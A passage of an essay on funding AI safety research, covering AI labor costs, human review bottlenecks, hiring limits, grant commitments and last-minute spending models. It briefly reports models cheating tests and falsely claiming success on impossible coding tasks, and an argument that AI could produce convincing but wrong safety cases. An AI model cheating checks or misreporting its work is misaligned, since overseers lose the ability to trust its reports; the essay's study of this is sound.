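An agent in Chen and colleagues' study cost about $4 an hour in model access. Ten runs of five agents for 48 hours come to at most 2,400 agent-hours, or $9,600. Having a researcher paid $150 an hour spend four hours judging each of the 1,601 methods would have cost about $960,000. Benchmarks made that unnecessary, but people had to choose and validate the benchmarks first, and the $4 doesn't include their time. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. They say that for now, understanding and verifying the agents' solutions takes them far less time than coming up with such solutions would.

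Checking can fall behind AI output even when experts agree on what counts as correct. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source software projects and flagged 23,019 possible security flaws, according to the technology site Techzine. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of them, under 8 percent, and found about nine in ten of those to be real.

Much alignment research has no agreed standard for judging results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Researchers can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests reveal, which people are often bad at. Training on human approval makes this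 worse because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry that many papers may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten papers each have a 30 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all wrong is at least 10 percent. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and a reviewer with hundreds of papers to read is less likely to notice the shared assumptions.

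This argument is mostly theoretical. The best evidence for it comes from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time. This shows that models make misleading claims, but people caught these cases, so it doesn't show that reviewers would miss them. The Anthropic studies don't refute the argument either, because both teams deliberately chose problems that a computer can score. In CES terms, AI and human work look like fairly close substitutes on such problems, and probably like complements in judging whether a whole model is safe.

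One proposal from Bowkis and colleagues would reduce reviewers' workload. An AI system would regularly condense a large body of research into a few new results, chosen so that another system could predict the original conclusions from them. Human reviewers would check only these new results. Nobody knows yet how much this would leave out.

### Access and computing

Outside funders can buy AI labor only if companies sell it. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at what is now Coefficient Giving, discussed whether companies would still do so during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. A company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models for its own use. It might also charge more than a charity can pay, because the same chips could be training the next model. Cotra expected AI labor to remain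 on sale at the start, when the leading companies would probably still be closely matched, but was very unsure about what would follow. The Fermat proof came from an internal Anthropic model, though the company describes that model as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1.

AI companies could do the safety work themselves with the models they keep. But Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, notes that none has committed a particular fraction of its AI labor to safety. Cotra thought a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 of them to it.

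A foundation can partly protect itself against rising computing prices. Cotra suggested holding shares in companies such as Nvidia, or buying chips and renting them out until they are needed. Suppose computing becomes five times as expensive and the value of these assets also rises fivefold. A foundation without them could buy a fifth of the computing it had planned, while one with half its money in them could buy 60 percent. Owning chips doesn't provide access to the best models, though, so the foundation would also need an agreement with an AI company.

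Experiments use computing power too, and adding AI researchers can't always make up for a shortage of it. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour on one chip. They expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works for days, so testing each fix would take many long runs. Alignment research might then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

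Foundations may also be slow to buy AI labor. Cotra said that a junior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving typically makes the case for a grant to a manager, who must then convince someone more senior, sometimes through four layers. She doubted that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on one kind of automated research. The decision would be easier if AI systems had already taken over much of the foundation's own work, but they might become very good at technical research while still making serious mistakes in grantmaking.

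### Saving money to buy AI labor later

In Forethought's 2026 podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss a much larger bet on AI labor. MacAskill argues that large donors should invest most of their money now and give it away during the intelligence explosion. He and Davidson think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then, because markets have not yet priced in how much AI will matter. AI systems that can fully replace human workers would also remove the hiring problems that slow organizations' growth. Donors who adapt faster than large institutions might find extraordinary bargains for a while.

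The most detailed reply is Carol N's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Manifund, 2026). Carol N says a draft by MacAskill suggests that a large donor might give about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029. Carol N would give 30 to 50 percent, mainly because other donors' money is also invested in AI. In Carol N's example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of all philanthropic funding this year. If the donor waits until that money has grown tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other donors may eventually give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion would be 1 percent of the total.

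The example assumes that a donation's value depends on its share of all funding, which is close to the logarithmic rule that Cotton-Barratt used. Under that rule, cheaper AI labor doesn't help a donor who saves, because everyone else's dollars also buy more research and the two effects cancel exactly. Saving can still be better than giving now if other donors are slow or give to different causes. That is quite possible, since grantmakers are scarce and nobody knows how much of the new AI wealth will go to safety. Carol N's figure of a trillion dollars a year is best read as an extreme case.

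Carol N also argues that early grants give new organizations time to build trust and let donors learn from their mistakes. Carol N thinks that handing a foundation's money to AI systems once they are good enough to run the foundation comes uncomfortably close to letting AI take over. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on the reply, calls MacAskill's position "bonkers". He thinks the money would arrive either too late to prevent a disaster or when funding was abundant and the best opportunities were gone.

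People in this dispute disagree partly about what the money is for. As Carol N explains, MacAskill thinks that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in how good they are, so improving them could be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to wait than one who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe, because the second donor needs the research finished before dangerous systems arrive. The best opportunity to buy AI labor may come only shortly before then.

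The nearest thing to a formal model of buying AI labor is the optional "fire alarm" in Cook and Corlouer's model, a last burst of spending shortly before AGI. Cook says this crudely represents automated science arriving before AGI, since the model can make research spending more productive after the alarm. But the model has no separate term for labor, so it can't show what happens if the funder has plenty of money and too few reviewers.

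Some writers take positions in between. One estimates that AI safety philanthropy has around thirty times as much money available as existing organizations can use, and thinks AI labor is one of the few things that might absorb it, but still advises donors to give more now. Cotra suggested that foundations regularly test how much of their grantees' work AI systems can do, account separately for their spending on AI labor, and consider favoring research that is easy to automate, such as mathematics.

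MacAskill himself considers the case for waiting much weaker for small donors, and thinks the best use of money now may be to help donors give more, and more effectively, later. He also worries that large-scale philanthropy may depend on learning step by step from real-world experience, which AI labor could not speed up. Human review could also be a bottleneck. In the example with strong complements, 100 people limit research effort to 126 even if the fund has grown a hundredfold, so a donor who plans to buy AI labor in 2030 may need to start paying for reviewers and benchmarks now.

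## Why the best timing of labor differs from the best timing of spending

A funder who pays reviewers now in order to use AI labor in 2030 spends a little money early to make a lot of money useful later. The same reasoning applies to research staff. A funder can save money but not working time, so if nobody employs a researcher in 2027, that year of work is lost. Hiring twice as many people later could make up for it, but staff can grow only so fast. So a funder who wants a large staff shortly before a deadline has to start hiring long before spending most of the money.

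Few people would dispute that money, unlike working time, can be saved for later. The difference between the best timing of labor and that of spending depends mainly on the limit to growth, and would disappear without it.

### Without a limit on hiring

If every researcher costs the same amount w, however many the funder employs, and people can start and leave at any time, then labor in year t is

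L(t) = S(t) / w

where S(t) is spending that year. The best schedule for labor is then the best schedule for spending divided by w, so the funder needs only one plan. A fund of $1,000 million buys 3,333 researcher-years at $0.3 million each, in whichever years the funder likes. If research is worth most in year five, the funder can invest everything for four years and hire the whole staff at the end. At a 5 percent return, that would buy 22 percent more labor.

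Rising wages reduce how much labor the money buys, but labor and spending still peak in the same year. Doubling the payroll may add only 26 percent more people, and they work in the year they are paid. A hiring cap separates the two schedules because the number of staff this year then depends on the number last year. Training has a similar effect because the funder pays for it before the useful work begins.

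### A five-year example

In another example, two funders each have the same $1 billion to spend on a field of 100 researchers that can grow by at most 40 percent a year, and only research done within five years counts. One funder starts growing the field immediately, while the other keeps it at 100 people for two more years to see how AI develops.

| Year | Staff, growth at once | Payroll, $ million | Staff, growth two years later | Payroll, $ million |
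|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 140 | 42 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 196 | 59 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 274 | 82 | 140 | 42 |
| 5 | 384 | 115 | 196 | 59 |
| Total | 1,095 | 328 | 636 | 191 |

A funder can buy at most 1,095 researcher-years, about a third of what the fund could pay for without the cap. Waiting saves $138 million but loses 459 researcher-years. To make up that loss in year five, the funder who waits would need 655 researchers, nearly five times as many as the field had the year before. More money doesn't help, because even the funder who starts at once has $672 million that the field can't use for staff.

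Under the better plan, the funder spends 3 percent of the fund in the first year and 12 percent in the fifth, and 60 percent of the payroll falls in the last two years. Someone who saw only the accounts might still conclude that the funder was saving its money for later, although the field was growing as fast as it could from the beginning.

The example also gives a value for each additional researcher. Write g for the yearly growth limit and V(t) for the total researcher-years that one more person in year t makes possible by the deadline:

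V(t) = 1 + (1 + g) × V(t + 1)

Someone who joins in year five adds one researcher-year, so V(5) = 1. Working backward gives V(3) = 4.4 and V(1) = 10.9. This assumes that the new person helps the field grow as much as anyone else does, which is truer of a senior researcher than of a beginner.

Extra money adds no researcher-years unless it raises the limit on how fast the field can grow. Raising that limit is probably the best use for some of the spare $672 million, and it helps most when done early. If better recruiting or more managers let the field grow by 50 percent instead of 40 between the first and second years, the total rises by 71 researcher-years, compared with only 27 for the same improvement between the fourth and fifth years.

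Spending of this kind is hard to classify as giving now or giving later. The essay *patient vs urgent longtermism* argues that most of what donors concerned with the far future call spending is investment, because research, careers and community-building should return more resources later. A simple model in *movement building and investing to give later* suggests that saving money makes sense only if future spending can still bring in new people efficiently. If many of them can join only through slow contact with existing members, a donor who saves may later be unable to recruit the people the money was meant for.

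*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* derives an extreme version of this. If money substitutes for people most easily in recruiting, a patient movement eventually devotes almost all its spending to recruiting, even though its labor levels off. That result describes a very distant future, but funders in the five-year example have the same reason to spend on growth, since they have more money than people.

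### An input that can move overnight

A deadline creates a timing problem even without hiring limits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any advance in capability by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final AI system would pose a monthly risk about 57 times the ceiling. Building enough knowledge to prevent this takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company devotes all its computing power to safety, and the schedule allows 30 months for all development.

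One workable policy in Gan's model is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research first, then develop the AI system along the usual path. Because its computing power keeps growing, the company can later follow that path with a smaller share of its chips and continue safety research with the rest. This works because the company can reassign chips almost immediately.

People would take longer. In a rough adaptation, knowledge grows in proportion to staff, and a company starts with a quarter of the safety researchers it needs and expands that staff by 40 percent a year. The same 17.2 months of full-scale work would take about 38 months, which is too long for the schedule. At the same growth rate, a company that started with half the staff it needed would finish in 24 months. So initial staff size can determine whether a safety plan is feasible, even for a company with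 unlimited money.

### When pay rises with the size of the field

In the five-year example, pay stays at $0.3 million even as the field nearly quadruples. With a limited labor supply elasticity, early growth costs much more:

| Labor supply elasticity | Researcher-years, growth at once | Cost, $ million | Researcher-years, growth two years later | Cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (constant pay) | 1,095 | 328 | 636 | 191 |
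| 2 | 1,095 | 524 | 636 | 222 |
| 1 | 1,095 | 873 | 636 | 264 |
| 0.5 | 881 | 1,000 | 636 | 398 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the money runs out before the field reaches its full size. The best plan is to grow to 196 people by year three and then level off at about 223, each earning roughly $1.5 million. Growing at once still produces 245 more researcher-years than waiting, but each extra researcher-year costs about $2.5 million, compared with $0.3 million when pay is constant.

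Rising pay therefore weakens the case both for rapid growth and for a burst of hiring at the end. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no hiring cap, the cheapest way to buy a given amount of labor would be to employ the same number of people every year, because payroll grows faster than headcount. The cap prevents the funder from reaching that number immediately.

### When AI labor arrives in the last year

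Suppose that in year five AI systems can do a researcher-year of work for $100,000 without supervision. Waiting then yields more total labor, counting people and AI together. The funder who grew the field at once has $672 million left and gets about 7,800 researcher-years in total, while the funder who waited has $809 million left and gets about 8,700.

If each person can direct and check at most five researcher-years of AI work, the result reverses. The larger staff can use 1,921 researcher-years of AI labor and the smaller one only 980, for totals of about 3,015 and 1,616. Growing immediately now gains about 1,400 researcher-years instead of 459. Both funders still have hundreds of millions of dollars left.

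In this example, waiting is better only if one person can supervise more than about 37 researcher-years of AI work. If AI labor is ten times cheaper, that threshold rises to about 345, because both funders can then afford far more of it than their staff can supervise. A donor who saves for cheap AI labor is therefore betting mainly that the work will need little human judgment.

### Money that has to come before the work

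A lab can't responsibly offer someone a three-year job on a one-year grant. Funders therefore have to promise money well before they pay it out, and the promises follow a different schedule from both spending and labor. Suppose the first funder in the five-year example always guarantees payroll for the current year and the next. By the start of year four, it has promised all $328 million but paid only $131 million, and researchers have done 40 percent of the work.

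FAR.AI, a nonprofit safety lab founded in 2022, expanded in this order. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the lab announced that it had obtained commitments of more than $30 million during 2025 and would grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers over the next year, with long-term positions. At $0.3 million each, 30 researchers would cost $9 million a year. The commitments would cover that for more than three years if spent on nothing else, but they also have to fund fellowships, events and a new technical governance team. Doubling in a year is far above the 40 percent limit in the example, which may be too low for a lab of 15.

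Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, argues that organizations need calendar time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. That would pay 100 researchers $0.3 million each a year for more than five years. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes 2026 as partly preparation for the funder's own larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

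Biomedical research provides good evidence on what happens when promised money arrives late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories whose main NIH grant came up for renewal between 2005 and 2018. All the grants were renewed, but for over 20 percent the new money came more than 30 days late. The study used tax records to compare staff in the laboratories with late funding to staff whose funding continued without a break.

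In laboratories with only one such grant, a gap raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. Graduate students and postdocs were twice as likely as the average staff member to leave work because of a gap, while the researchers found no effect on faculty. About half of those who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country permanently. Among people who kept working there, earnings fell 20 percent behind those of colleagues without a gap.

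These short delays had large effects, and gaps of over 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. But if a fifth of renewals involve a gap and a laboratory loses 3 percent of its people in each gap, the average loss is only about 0.6 percent per renewal. An individual laboratory may lose more, because the 3 percent excludes people who found another job in the country. One scientist Tham and colleagues interviewed lost a technician to another job before the money came.

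Laboratories with several main NIH grants lost nobody because of a funding gap. A safety lab could get some of the same protection from several funders whose grants end at different times, even if none can promise money for long. FAR.AI's commitments came from at least five funders.

Researchers don't seem to value long grants very highly. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed professors at major American research universities about hypothetical grants. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of a grant for one more year to spend it, and valued a 1 percent larger grant almost four times as much as a 1 percent longer one. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on other professors. Realistic changes in grant size or length changed professors' chance of choosing any given research strategy by only 1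 or 2 percentage points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Myers and Tham surveyed professors, who usually keep their jobs when a grant ends and whom the funding gaps in the other study didn't hurt. They didn't survey the postdocs and technicians whose pay depends on the grants. Most researchers at a nonprofit safety lab are in a similar position to those postdocs, though many could find a well-paid job at an AI company. Long commitments are therefore probably worth more to a nonprofit than the survey suggests, mainly because they help it recruit and keep people.

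Founders face the same problem before they have any staff. *we need unhobbled donors* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, argues that with so few large funders, nobody can credibly promise an ambitious founder future funding, which makes leaving a secure job riskier. It urges individual donors to give quickly and start organizations that larger funders can expand later. In the five-year example, a second fund of $1 billion arriving in year three would add no researchers, but a small donor starting the growth earlier would have made both funds more useful.

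Donors whose wealth is still tied up can bring some of their giving forward. *we need unhobbled donors* suggests that Anthropic employees borrow against future donations or swap with donors to other causes. In a swap, the other donor would fund AI safety now, and the employee would later give to that donor's cause. A loan has to be repaid even if the shares fall, so borrowing makes sense only for a small part of what someone expects to give.

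A funder who has promised a lab three years of money, however, can't easily move it if the lab does badly or a better project appears. Starting small reduces this risk. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's program for founders of new AI safety organizations, offers $200,000 to $2 million at first, then $2 million to $20 million, and finally $20 million to $200 million or more, according to Manifund. For an established team, a funder could instead promise a year's notice before ending support, which would give staff time to find other work without committing the funder to the lab's full budget for years.

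### A burst of spending at the end

Some donors want to keep money until they can see that AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer model this with an optional "fire alarm." When it goes off, the funder learns when AGI will arrive and spends a fixed share of the remaining money at a steady rate until then. In relative terms, the discounted probability of success was 36 percent higher than with no alarm when the funder spent 10 percent of the remaining money over six months, and 56 percent higher when the funder spent 20 percent over a year.

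With the essay's starting capital of $4 billion, these bursts would come to $400 million in six months or $800 million in a year. At $0.3 million per researcher-year, either would pay almost 2,700 researchers for the whole period if all of it went to salaries. A field of 600 people growing at 40 percent a year would add only about 110 in six months, and the new researchers' pay over those months would total around $8 million.

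Cook and Corlouer allowed for this kind of difficulty. They expected very low returns to research spending during the alarm, so they set its exponent at 0.05, compared with 0.3 in normal times. People might panic, the most useful work might have to happen inside secure facilities, and money might motivate researchers less if they believed AGI was near. On the other hand, everyone would know more about what AGI looked like, and some people would work harder.

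With an exponent that low, a funder that cut research spending during the alarm to a thousandth, for example from $400 million to $400,000, would still get about 71 percent as much new research, which is a strange result. The gains of 36 and 56 percent are therefore weak evidence for holding a large reserve, since in the model almost any amount of last-minute spending produces most of the benefit.

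The calculation also contains the error about units of money mentioned earlier. The critic was Philip Trammell, and the problem is easy to reproduce. Take a spending rate of $800 million a year, which uses up $400 million in six months:

| Unit of money | Spending rate | Rate to the power 0.3 (normal) | Rate to the power 0.05 (alarm) | Alarm result as a share of normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 800,000,000 | 469 | 2.8 | 0.6% |
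| Millions of dollars | 800 | 7.4 | 1.4 | 19% |
| Billions of dollars | 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 106% |

Counting money in dollars makes the same spending nearly useless during the alarm, while counting it in billions makes it more productive than usual. A correct equation would give the same comparison in any unit. Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, and that with money in millions, the lower exponent at least reduces returns as intended. He proposed keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying by a constant during the alarm, which would solve the problem. He later called his version "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't recomputed the results, so the 36 and 56 percent figures shouldn't guide how much money anyone keeps in reserve.

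In Cook and Corlouer's test, the possibility of a late burst during the alarm made it best to spend more beforehand, which they found somewhat surprising. A likely reason is that their model makes existing research more useful during the alarm, so that doubling it beforehand multiplies the results of last-minute research by 1.23. But Cook wrote elsewhere that good opportunities after an alarm would probably mean spending less now than the main results recommend, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

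Existing researchers would do most of the work after an alarm, because they can drop their current projects within days. In the five-year example, the 384 people in the larger field could do 192 researcher-years of work in six months, compared with 98 for the 196 people in the smaller one. Money saved for the end would be most useful for things the staff could use immediately, such as computing power and AI labor. A lab can sign contracts and set up secure systems years before it needs them, but someone has to plan for this early enough.

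### Very short timelines

People who expect transformative AI within a year or two may object that there is no time to build anything. The benefit of growth does depend heavily on the deadline:

| Deadline | Researcher-years without growth | Researcher-years with 40% growth | Cost with growth, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 2 years | 200 | 240 | 72 |
| 3 years | 300 | 436 | 131 |
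| 5 years | 500 | 1,095 | 328 |
| 8 years | 800 | 3,439 | 1,032 |

With two years left, growth adds 20 percent, or only 10 percent if newcomers do half a year's work in their first year. If newcomers also take up much of their colleagues' time, hiring them may add nothing. The objection is right about most training programs, and a funder with such short timelines should mainly help experienced people do more. But the objection doesn't support saving the money, because that funder has even less time to use it later.

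If the deadline is eight years away, growing the field as fast as possible would cost slightly more than the entire fund. At that point money is scarce again, and the funder has to choose which years to spend it in, much as in the ordinary models. The case for growing as fast as possible is therefore strongest for deadlines between about three and seven years away. A larger fund would extend that range, and higher pay would shorten it.

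### A staff that outlives its deadline

If AI takes longer than expected, a funder who grew the field quickly may run out of money for its large payroll. This isn't a serious problem in the example with constant pay, because after five years the field costs $115 million a year and the remaining $672 million would pay everyone for almost six more years.

With an elasticity of 1, the same 384 researchers cost $443 million a year by the end, and the remaining $127 million pays them for about three and a half months. Many would then lose their jobs, as happened to biomedical postdocs when the NIH budget stopped growing. The objection is much stronger if hiring pushes up pay.

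A funder can avoid most of the danger by stopping growth earlier. If the field stays at 196 people from year three onward, it produces 828 researcher-years by year five instead of 1,095, but costs only $435 million at an elasticity of 1. The rest of the fund would pay the same staff for almost five more years. Giving up a quarter of the labor in the first five years so that the field can last nearly ten seems worthwhile for anyone who is very unsure when AGI will arrive.

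### Training for problems that disappear

Early hires may also spend years on problems that turn out not to matter. Ord warned about this nearsightedness in his essay for the Global Priorities Project, and AI safety researchers have good reason to worry about it. In the essay by Cook and Corlouer, Cook guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050.

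Growing the field early can be better than waiting even if all the early research turns out to be worthless. In the five-year example, the field that grew at once does 659 researcher-years of useful work in the last two years alone, compared with 336 for the field that waited. Waiting would do as well only if researchers in the larger field were about half as productive per person as those in the smaller one.

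That could happen if researchers defended the methods they had learned instead of changing direction. It seems more likely among people trained in only one technique than among those who learned to design experiments and find mistakes in them. A funder worried about obsolescence should therefore favor training that carries over to new problems, and pay people for the time it takes to switch.

Early research can also help show which problems matter. Ord accepted this, and a commenter on his essay compared such research to software development, where a team often learns more from trying something small than from making a long plan. If researchers postponed all work until the problems were clear, they would probably take longer to recognize them, and the field would then have few people able to supervise newcomers.
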